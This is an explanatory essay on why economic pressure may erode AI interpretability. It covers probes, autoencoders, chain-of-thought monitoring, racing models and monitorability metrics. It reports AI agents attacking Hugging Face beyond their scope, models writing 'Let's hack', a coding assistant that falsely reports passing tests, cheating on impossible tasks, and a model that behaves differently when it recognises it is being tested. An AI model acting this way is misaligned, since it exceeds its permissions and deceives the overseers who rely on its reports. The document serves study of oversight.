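# Economic pressures on keeping interpretability in AI development

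## What is interpretability, and what does it mean to keep or discard it?

Interpretability is the set of methods and model properties that let people understand how an AI system reaches its outputs. It is needed because of how developers build these systems. A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers do not choose the weights by hand. They design a training process that adjusts them until the network does well at predicting text or finishing tasks. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

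In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares AI systems with ordinary software. A character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer wrote it. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at any precise level why it chose one word over another. Amodei says such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah. They can solve problems in strange ways. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Where a person would use simple carries, the network used a Fourier transform, a technique for splitting signals into waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, every frontier developer (a company that trains the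 most capable general-purpose models) had a team working to find out what its own AI was doing.

### Four forms of interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal parts to find which computations they perform. Researchers work from activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Studying one neuron at a time reveals only a little, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are active at once.

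A sparse autoencoder is a much simpler, two-layer network meant to undo the mixing. One layer turns the activations into a far longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and the other rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few non-zero numbers, so each number tends to stand for one recognisable thing, which researchers call a feature. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts or more. Features that trigger one another form a circuit. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature sets off a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" sets off "Austin".

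The resulting picture leaves a lot out. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect one property, such as a harmful request. In the simplest version, researchers average the activations over a prompt to get a list of numbers x, and training finds a list of weights w, one for each number, and a constant b. The probe flags the prompt when σ(w·x + b) > τ, where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1 and τ is a threshold the developer sets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.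 These probes are cheap to run because the model has already computed the activations while answering. Having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double the cost.

Probes have weaknesses too. The ones the DeepMind researchers trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the researchers changed the design. Attackers who adapt to the defence still get through at much the same rate. Probes also pick up correlations, so a probe can show that information about a harmful request is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it.

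The third form is reading the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. People or other programs can read it without access to the model's activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains why this text is informative. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which information moves up through a stack of layers and cannot flow back down. A result from the upper layers can re-enter at the bottom only if the model writes it out as text. Any sufficiently long line of reasoning therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, and people can usually follow it because models learn from human writing.

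Models have written "Let's hack" before misbehaving. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators found a record of one agent's reasoning, Axios reports. The agent noted that the exploit was out of scope, but wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Researchers define monitorability as how well an observer can predict a model's relevant behaviour from its visible reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) identifies two measurable parts of it: legibility, whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A legible chain of thought can still leave out an important step. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write its reasoning down, so the absence of anything suspicious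 in the text is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Finally, developers can build a model so that its workings are readable from the start. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with most of the weights forced to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do a given task. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later component copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the quoted text. The model could still do the task with the rest of the network switched off,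 but failed when only the circuit was removed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this analysis to single weights, and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero ones have an explanation of their own, far more than in ordinary models.

### Tools and built-in properties

Autoencoders and probes are tools that researchers apply to a finished model without changing it, whereas weight sparsity is a property that a model has only if its developer built it that way. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) organise their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* around this distinction. They consider interpretability built in if the model computes its output through the readable parts, so that changing those parts directly changes the output.

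A readable chain of thought is a property of the model, although it came about largely as a by-product. It depends on the transformer design and on training that starts from human language. The program that monitors the chain of thought is a tool, and it is useless if the chain of thought isn't readable.

Budget pressure is the main threat to interpretability tools, while pressure on performance is the main threat to interpretability built into a model. A tool requires salaries, computing time and perhaps some delay before a release. A company can drop it when money is short and resume it later without customers noticing. A developer has to commit to a built-in property before or during training, and reversing that choice means training another model. If the property makes the model slower or less capable, users notice in every answer, and a rival without the constraint sells a better product.

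The chain of thought has so far been a lucky exception, because writing out the reasoning makes models more capable as well as easier to read. The exception lasts only as long as no other design performs better. One candidate is latent reasoning, in which the model reasons in its activations instead of in text.

A model can also lose interpretability gradually. In a concept bottleneck model, the network must first identify a set of concepts that humans have named, then answer from those concepts alone. This tends to reduce accuracy because the named concepts miss information the task needs. Some designers have therefore added a side channel that carries other information past the bottleneck. Performance recovers, but part of the answer now comes from information nobody can read. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that developers should treat interpretability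 as a design constraint from the outset, but they concede that such constraints trade off against raw capacity. They add that competing companies may resist transparency to protect their intellectual property.

### Four points of loss

AI development can lose interpretability at four points: when nobody funds the research, when nobody publishes the result, when nobody uses the method in training or release decisions, and when the next generation of models lacks the property that made earlier ones readable. To see how these differ, suppose a company sells a coding assistant that sometimes tells users their program has passed its tests when the assistant never ran them. Its chain of thought contains lines such as "tests are slow, report success", and a probe could detect the same pattern in its activations.

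Interpretability can first be lost at the funding stage. Suppose two researchers ask for three months and some computing time to investigate odd behaviour in an AI assistant, but their manager moves them to a project to make it faster, so whatever they would have found stays unknown. This loss is the hardest for outsiders to detect because an experiment that nobody ran leaves no record.

Suppose instead that the researchers get their three months and build a probe that works. The company may still keep the result to itself, because it exposes a fault in a product on sale or because the probe would help competitors. The company still has the result, but other developers whose assistants have the same fault do not learn how to look for it. Some results also go unshared because they do not suit a journal. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, released a set of findings informally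 because they did not consider them a good fit for a paper. Those findings would otherwise have stayed inside one team.

Publishing a finding does not guarantee that the company will use it. The company's release team might read the paper, learn that the probe flags a few sessions in every hundred, and still ship the assistant on schedule because a fix would take six weeks. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider monitorability when they make this kind of decision, for example by going back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to read during training.

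AI companies already use interpretability in practice. Google has added probes that detect misuse to the version of Gemini its customers use. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes another case, from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in alignment tests before its release, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the pattern of activations associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved roughly 8 per cent of the time.

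Suppose the invented company does everything right by funding the work, publishing it and fixing the assistant. A year later it releases a successor that does more of its reasoning in activations. The old probe does not fit the new network, but researchers can train another if they have examples of the behaviour. The new model may still misreport its tests, but it no longer writes a sentence like the one about slow tests that would reveal this to a reader. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is about this kind of loss of readable reasoning.

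### "Does not work" and "does not pay"

A developer may give up a method for the good reason that it doesn't work. One way to distinguish this from economic pressure is to ask whether the developer would keep the method if it were free. If so, the method works but isn't worth its cost to the developer; otherwise, it doesn't work.

Sparse autoencoders are the best-documented case of a method that fell short on its merits. Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training examples. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector using about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar tricks. The team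 gave autoencoder research a lower priority because of this and parallel work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also match autoencoders on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting faulty datasets.

Weight-sparse models contain real circuits that people can read, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI call the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that they will ever reach the frontier. Google DeepMind sees some progress on models designed to be readable, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for frontier models. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) finds that such models typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. Gao, Meng and colleagues think a model can be readable and still perform well, but their catalogue also records difficulties.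 Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which are built from curves that a person can plot and inspect, often train unstably and do worse than standard networks as they grow. Strict concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy at any size because they discard information the task needs. The published results for codebook features, which force activations into combinations of entries from a learned list, come from fairly small language models.

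When a DeepMind team stepped back from the field's best-known technique, its stated reasons were mostly technical, and the method that did best in the comparison, a probe, is also a form of interpretability. From outside, such a decision looks like competition pushing out safety research, because evidence that a method does not work is often read as evidence that it is unprofitable. Some caution about stated reasons is fair, since no company gains by announcing that it cut safety research to save money.

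In practice, usefulness and cost are also judged together. DeepMind's team wrote in its later account that autoencoders did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. Judgements of usefulness also depend on what is measured. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post written against the DeepMind team's approach, objects that interpretability methods carry the extra cost of looking inside a model and must still outperform methods that don't. If task performance is the measure, the work that survives is whatever scored best, and a method that improves understanding without improving the score will look like a failure even if it costs nothing.

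## Why might competing companies invest too little in interpretability?

Whether a developer keeps a method that works depends on who benefits from it and who pays for it. A company underinvests, in the economic sense, when it spends less than everyone affected by its choice would together want it to.

### A rule for keeping or dropping a readable property

The following rule is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers are invented. Take the company whose coding assistant misreports its tests. It is planning the next version and has to decide whether to keep the assistant's reasoning readable. It keeps the property if

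G + hH > C + L

G is the company's private gain from readability, such as faster debugging or customers who pay extra for it. H is the expected harm that readability prevents, no matter who would have suffered it, and h is the share of that harm the company would have borne, for instance through lawsuits. C is the direct cost in salaries and computing time. L is the profit the company loses to rivals whose models are faster or more capable because they gave up readability.

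Let h = 0.1 and, in millions of dollars, G = 30, H = 200, C = 20 and L = 60. The left side is 30 + 0.1 × 200 = 50 and the right side is 80, so the company drops the property.

The company would decide differently if every rival had to bear the same cost, because nobody could then win customers by leaving out the property. L would fall to nearly zero, and the comparison would be 50 against 20. The decision would also change if G rose to 65 while rivals stayed unconstrained, because 85 is more than 80, or if the law made the company pay for more than a quarter of the harm.

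Society would weigh the same decision differently because it bears all of H, so it counts the full 200 million where the company counted 20 million. Most of L is money that changes hands. If 50 million of the 60 million goes to rivals, the economy loses only 10 million. The total benefits are then 230 million and the total costs 30 million. Even if G consists only of customers taken from other companies and all of L is waste, the benefits still exceed the costs, by 200 million to 80 million.

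A low enough H does change the answer. Someone who puts the expected harm at 40 and counts all of L as waste will agree with the company. The rule also leaves out the effect on users. If all developers keep a property that makes models slower, L disappears, but users everywhere get slower models, and the harm avoided has to outweigh that as well.

### Where the private and social sums part

Four familiar market failures can push the company's sum away from society's. They make h small, G small or L large.

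Harm to third parties keeps h small. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, illustrates this with a Volkswagen recall of over 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault. A failure could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the purchase. A company has little financial reason to prevent such harm unless courts or regulators make it pay. Even then, it can't pay more than it has. If an accident would bankrupt the company, the company loses no more when the damage is ten times larger.

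Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Responsibility for an AI system's output is split among the company that trained the model, the one that built the application and the one that deployed it. A victim may not know whom to sue or be able to show which design choice caused the damage.

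G stays small when rivals can copy research results. If the company pays two researchers to work out how to detect misreported tests, and they publish the method, competitors can train the same kind of probe for much less. Askell and colleagues briefly mention this free-riding on the front-runner's research as one advantage of entering a market late. Cheap copying is good for society because more assistants get fixed, but it gives the company a reason to spend less on the research or keep the result secret. However, easier copying also reduces what a company gains by being first, which weakens its motive to race.

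G is also small because buyers cannot observe how safe an AI system is. In the textbook case, customers know how safe a product is and pay more for a safer one. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems with aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Interpretability could in principle supply that information, but Bengio and colleagues judge current techniques unreliable. They also say that developers cannot currently give the quantified assurance that buyers get in mature safety-critical industries. A company that has done careful interpretability work therefore has trouble proving to customers that its model is safer than a rival's.

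Companies can lack information too. The H in the rule is the company's own estimate, and Askell and colleagues warn that an overconfident company will spend too little on reducing risk. A company with a low H has less reason to look inside its model, so it may never find the evidence that would have raised its estimate.

Competition increases what a developer stands to lose by investing in interpretability. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that governments face a similar choice when they see AI as a strategic contest. They also write that interpretability and verification tools are rarely competitive on performance in practice, which adds directly to the developer's loss.

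The theory gives good reasons to expect some underinvestment, but the data do not yet show how much. Bengio and colleagues say that companies "may" face a disadvantage if they invest heavily in reducing risk, and they report others' argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk management. They list as open questions how far companies keep their voluntary commitments and what obstacles they face in doing so. They also find a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks, so nobody can reliably estimate H.

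### Two accounts of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of how a race can reduce safety even when the racers themselves suffer from accidents. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

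A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by skimping on safety.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team gains by changing its own choice while the others stay put. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

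s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at s = 1/2, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams settle at s = 1/5, an 80 per cent chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, the two-team race becomes completely safe and the five-team race drops to 60 per cent.

More information makes the two-team race at full enmity more dangerous. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, or if both teams learn each other's as well, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has a reason to gamble. AI companies publish test scores with their releases, so they are probably closer to the case in which every team knows the others' capabilities. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal,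 because a larger field then makes a weak, reckless winner less likely.

This model includes no outsiders, and a team that causes a disaster loses everything it had to gain. So h is in effect 1, yet teams still skimp on safety. Making developers pay for the harm they do would therefore not be enough in a race this intense. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. For interpretability, that would mean readable designs that perform almost as well as unreadable ones, so that a rival gains little by giving up readability.

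The assumptions are strong. There is a single race with one prize, every precaution slows a team down, and only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, AI companies release one model after another, and several earn money at once.

Askell and colleagues' argument also covers a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another with no finish line. They describe the result as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all behaved responsibly, but each expects to do better by cutting corners.

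The invented numbers from the decision rule illustrate this for two developers. If both keep the readable property, neither loses customers to the other, and each gains 50 − 20 = 30 million. If only one keeps it, that developer ends up at 50 − 80 = −30 million, and the other gains 50 million of the 60 million in profit that the first loses. If both drop it, both stay at zero.

| | Rival keeps it | Rival drops it |
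|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps it** | 30 for each | −30 for the developer, 50 for the rival |
| **Developer drops it** | 50 for the developer, −30 for the rival | 0 for each |

If the rival keeps the property, the developer earns 50 by dropping it instead of 30 by keeping it. If the rival drops it, the developer earns 0 by dropping it too, instead of −30. The rival has the same incentive, so both drop the property and earn 0, although each would have earned 30 if both had kept it.

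Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust each other more to cooperate, gain more when both cooperate, lose less by cooperating when the other doesn't, gain less by defecting when the other cooperates, and lose more when both defect. The effect of trust depends on the other conditions. In the table, trust makes no difference, because even a developer that is certain its rival will keep the property earns more by dropping it. Suppose instead that customers punish a company that drops the property while its rival keeps it, so that it gains 10 instead of 50. The developer's choice then depends on p, the probability it assigns to its rival keeping the property. It keeps the property if 30p − 30(1 − p) > 10p, which is true when p is above 0.6.

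The pressure may be weaker than the table suggests. Companies compete again with every release, so they can reward rivals for restraint or retaliate when they show none. Their staff often care about more than profit, and Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case. Being first may also be less of an advantage than people suppose. Askell and colleagues cite research finding that latecomers often do better, and they concede that much of the pressure disappears without at least a moderate first-mover advantage. The pharmaceutical industry also prizes speed but has not had a race to the bottom on safety, which they attribute to regulation, liability and customers making safety failures expensive.

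Cooperation on interpretability is particularly hard to sustain in such a repeated game, because companies can reward restraint only if they can see it. Askell and colleagues note that it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement. For example, a company cannot easily tell whether a rival has halved its interpretability team's computing budget.

### When accidents cost the customer money

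In both of these accounts, safety slows a company down. But some accidents cost the business that uses the AI money, and competition can then encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build it into their products. In its example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers when its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

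Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in the safety of its model. Tsoy measures this as n, an amount of safety training data.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own, k, to add.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and prices follow from what consumers will buy.

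A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/x^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b/x^β is the extra cost of accidents that better training could have avoided. x is the total effective safety data behind the firm's model, and β determines how quickly accidents decline as x grows. The firm's own data counts in full. The provider's data fits the firm's tasks less well, so an amount n counts only as n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1.

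Tsoy solves the steps in reverse, since everyone looks ahead. In the last step, a firm with lower costs sells more and takes sales from its competitors. In the step before, each firm therefore adds data until one more piece would cost more than it saves. If A is the sensitivity of the firm's profit to its costs, and λ is the price of a piece of data, the firm aims for a total of

x = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

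and buys whatever the provider has not already supplied. With β = 1, bA = 100 and λ = 1, for example, the target is 10. If the provider's data is worth 4 to the firm, the firm adds 6. If it is worth 12, the firm adds nothing.

Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lets one agency win bookings from another, which adds to that agency's profit but not to the industry's. Under Tsoy's formulas, when five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each firm aims for about one and a half times the safety data that would maximise their joint profit.

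More competition doesn't always bring more safety, because additional competitors also shrink each firm's profit, and a firm that earns less has less to protect. Each of ten agencies may well invest less than each of two would, although the ten still invest more than they would if they agreed to maximise their joint profit. As the products become more similar, the target first falls and then rises.

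The provider's safety data helps every customer at once, but the provider earns only the fees it negotiates with each one separately. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and has ρ = 0.5, and if the firms are still adding data of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that it invests about a quarter of what would maximise industry profit. The firms together would be willing to pay it to invest more, but one-to-one bargaining gives them no way to do so jointly. Tsoy says only that the provider "may" underinvest, because in some markets rivalry makes its safety data more valuable to individual firms than to the industry as a whole.

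Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so this second result matters more for interpretability than the first. A travel agency can collect examples of bad legal advice and train on them, but it usually cannot study the activations of a model it rents. If the provider does too little, its customers cannot make up the difference.

Minimum standards in this model never reduce total safety investment. A standard for the firms has no effect if they already exceed it. Otherwise, they must meet it, and the provider invests at least as much as before because each piece of its data saves all its customers money. A standard for the provider raises its investment, but if the firms are still adding data, they cut back by the same effective amount, so a moderate standard achieves the same level of safety for less money. If a standard is too strict, firms stop using the model or the provider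 leaves the market.

Fines for accidents increase investment by raising b, the cost of unsafe behaviour, but they also reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase investment without these drawbacks, but they cost public money, and their effect depends on who receives them. While the firms are buying safety data themselves, a subsidy to them increases the total amount of data, whereas a small subsidy to the provider mainly replaces data the firms would have bought. Shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the expense on.

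The optimistic results depend on an assumption in Tsoy's model that safety investment never makes the AI less useful, which removes the central problem for interpretability. The balance between safety and usefulness is already part of a, and more data only brings the AI closer to it. In the decision rule, this means L is zero. That may be roughly right for a probe that takes little compute and doesn't change the AI's answers, but it is wrong for a property like weight sparsity, which has so far made models much less efficient. It would also be wrong for readable reasoning if a less readable design performed better.

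Tsoy also restricts the analysis to small errors that more data can reduce, and says it does not cover catastrophic risks. He assumes that firms are similar, that enforcement is perfect, and that the AI model never enables one firm to drive the others out of business. His main welfare measure adds consumers' benefits to profits but leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. When he includes this harm in an appendix, the best level of safety investment can go up or down. It can go down because people use safer AI more, and some accidents happen however well the model is trained.

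### How a weak standard can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), however, find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that weak standards can make AI less safe. Their model has a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI, and a specialist, which adapts it to one field. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then sets an initial level of safety, and the specialist raises it. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

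In an example with invented numbers, revenue is twice the product's final level of safety, and the generalist and specialist share it equally. With no regulation, each does best by adding 0.5, so safety reaches 1.0 and each earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75 after costs. Now a regulator requires specialists, and only specialists, to reach 0.9. Although the product was already safer than that, the generalist can now add nothing, because the law forces the specialist to meet the standard alone. Safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9 because the specialist does only what the law requires. The specialist still makes a profit of 0.09, so it stays in business, while the generalist earns 0.9 instead of 0.75.

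Without the law, if the generalist had added nothing, the specialist would have stopped at 0.5 and both would have earned less. The standard can backfire because it guarantees the generalist a minimum that the specialist has to pay for. Laufer and colleagues find this effect across a wide range of settings, provided that the generalist invests something without regulation and the specialist is making a profit. In their own example with three specialist fields, which treats performance as a separate quality, a standard for specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three. Adding a standard for the generalist avoids this. Well-chosen standards for both can leave both better off, since each can count on the other to contribute.

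Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. But Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining, and its timing seems to matter. In their model, the parties fix the revenue shares before anyone invests, so the generalist can cut its spending and keep its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates afterwards. If it invests too little, its customers will have to spend more to meet the standard, so they will pay a lower fee.

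A comparable case for interpretability would be a law that requires hospitals to explain the advice their AI tools give but places no requirements on the company that trained the underlying model. If the suppliers of those tools have a long contract with that company on fixed terms, the company could spend less on making the model readable and leave the suppliers to add explanations as best they can. But if the suppliers negotiate after seeing the model, and will pay more for one whose reasoning they can follow, the law gives the company a reason to build one.

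## How much performance or money does interpretability cost?

Under the decision rule, the cost of interpretability is what a developer spends on salaries and computing time (C) plus the profit it loses to rivals with faster or more capable models (L). Both amounts depend heavily on the form of interpretability. A probe adds little to either, whereas OpenAI's weight-sparse models need at least a hundred times the computing power of ordinary models with the same ability.

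### Tools for finished models

Probes and autoencoders don't change a model's weights, so the model gives the same answers with the tool attached as without it. For *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, the interpretability start-up Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3-8B, a language model that Meta had already released. Llama itself was not retrained, so its performance did not drop.

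Performance can suffer when a developer acts on what the tool reveals. Goodfire also used the autoencoder's features to change Llama's outputs, and says it did so "while minimizing model performance degradation", which implies that the changes degraded performance somewhat. A probe that blocks requests will also make a service less useful if it blocks harmless ones. If a service receives ten million harmless requests a day and its probe wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will refuse ten thousand of them each day.

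Training interpretability tools takes computing power too. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that Gemma Scope, its public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour, that would cost a little over $100,000, not counting storage or failed attempts. The cost rises with model size, and frontier models are far larger than Gemma 2.

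Staff and delay can easily cost more. Suppose the two researchers who want three months to study the coding assistant each cost the company $1 million a year, including overheads. Their time costs $500,000. Suppose they then find with their probe that the assistant misreports its tests, and the fix delays the release by six weeks. If the new version would have added $2 million a week to profit, the delay costs $12 million, or 24 times as much as the research. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how finding a fault can cost a company far more than the research itself. The company therefore has some reason not to look unless it expects the fault to cost it more after release.

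### Models built to be readable

Many people assume that interpretable models must perform worse. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* attributes much of the doubt about the field to this assumption, which would mean that the best models will always be opaque.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against the idea that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information about a person. An algorithm called CORELS produced a short rule that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,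 and anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS.

Rudin also explains why such results should be common. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely at least one is simple enough to read. Readability can also raise accuracy, because an analyst who can follow a model notices errors in the data and corrects them before building the next version. Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take more computing and more expert time to build. She also argues that opaque models remain in use partly because they are profitable, since a company has trouble charging for a formula that its customers could write down.

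Rudin made this argument for structured data, meaning tables in which each column (age, blood pressure, number of prior offences) is a feature that means something to a person. A single pixel or word fragment means almost nothing to a person, so a network that works with pictures or text has to construct its own features, and a short list of rules cannot replace it. Rudin does cite readable image classifiers that perform almost as well as ordinary ones. But her paper predates today's large language models and contains no evidence about them, so it can't establish how much performance or money a frontier developer would give up to make its models readable.

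In late 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. The circuits for given tasks had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

A weight-sparse model needs a hundred to a thousand times more computing power, in training and in use, than an ordinary model of the same ability. One reason is that AI chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and zero weights scattered irregularly through a block save them almost no time. A company that spends $1 million a month running an ordinary model would have to spend between $100 million and $1 billion a month to serve the same customers with a weight-sparse one, which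 is more than it could plausibly gain from the model being easier to interpret.

In a model of fixed size, more zero weights make circuits clearer but predictions worse. A larger model can do a little better on both, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards. They also tried training a small sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections between the two, so that the sparse model could be used to explain what the ordinary one does on a narrow task. If this works for large models, developers could use weight sparsity to study finished models, at a one-off cost and without affecting the product customers use.

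Guide Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, claims that a different design sacrifices far less performance for interpretability. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, is a language model with eight billion weights that passes its internal state through a layer of concepts, with a side channel for information the concepts miss. Guide Labs named some of the concepts in advance, and the model learned others during training. The company says the model performs comparably to models trained on two to seven times as much data.

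If that is right, a readable language model can be competitive at this size. But the claim comes from Steerling's maker, and comparing Steerling with other companies' models mixes the effect of the concept layer with other differences in data and training. The cleanest way to isolate the layer's effect is to train the same model with and without it. Information that passes through the side channel also remains unreadable.

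### The monitorability tax

Written reasoning makes models more capable as well as easier to monitor, but each word of it takes computing power. Developers can save money by getting models to reason more briefly or by using a larger model that needs to write less. Either choice leaves a monitor with less to read. The extra cost of choosing the more readable option is called the monitorability tax.

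To estimate it, researchers first need to measure monitorability. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced a set of tests for this at OpenAI. A companion article, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt and ask whether a monitor can tell that it affected the answer. For example, the researchers add a note to a multiple-choice question that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
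- Process tests use problems with only a few known solutions. A physics question about the speed of a short-lived particle, for instance, can be solved through time dilation or one of two related ideas, and the monitor has to find one of these in the model's reasoning.
- Outcome-property tests check for behaviour that the researchers can establish independently. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and a good monitor should notice.

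The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate:

monitorability = TPR × TNR

TPR is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and clears 95 per cent of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If a model cheats once in a hundred tasks, a monitor that never flags cheating is right 99 per cent of the time, but its TPR and its score are both zero. The product also lets researchers compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does. Guan and colleagues adjust the formula for two of the three types of test. Intervention tests use a modified TPR, because the model might have chosen D without the professor's note. Process tests use only the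 TPR, because a model that gets a wrong answer may still have used a valid method and made an arithmetic mistake.

With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, the chain of thought alone revealed much more than the model's actions and final answers did. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues use the scores for actions and answers alone as a guide to how well monitoring would still work if models moved to latent reasoning, and those scores were middling.

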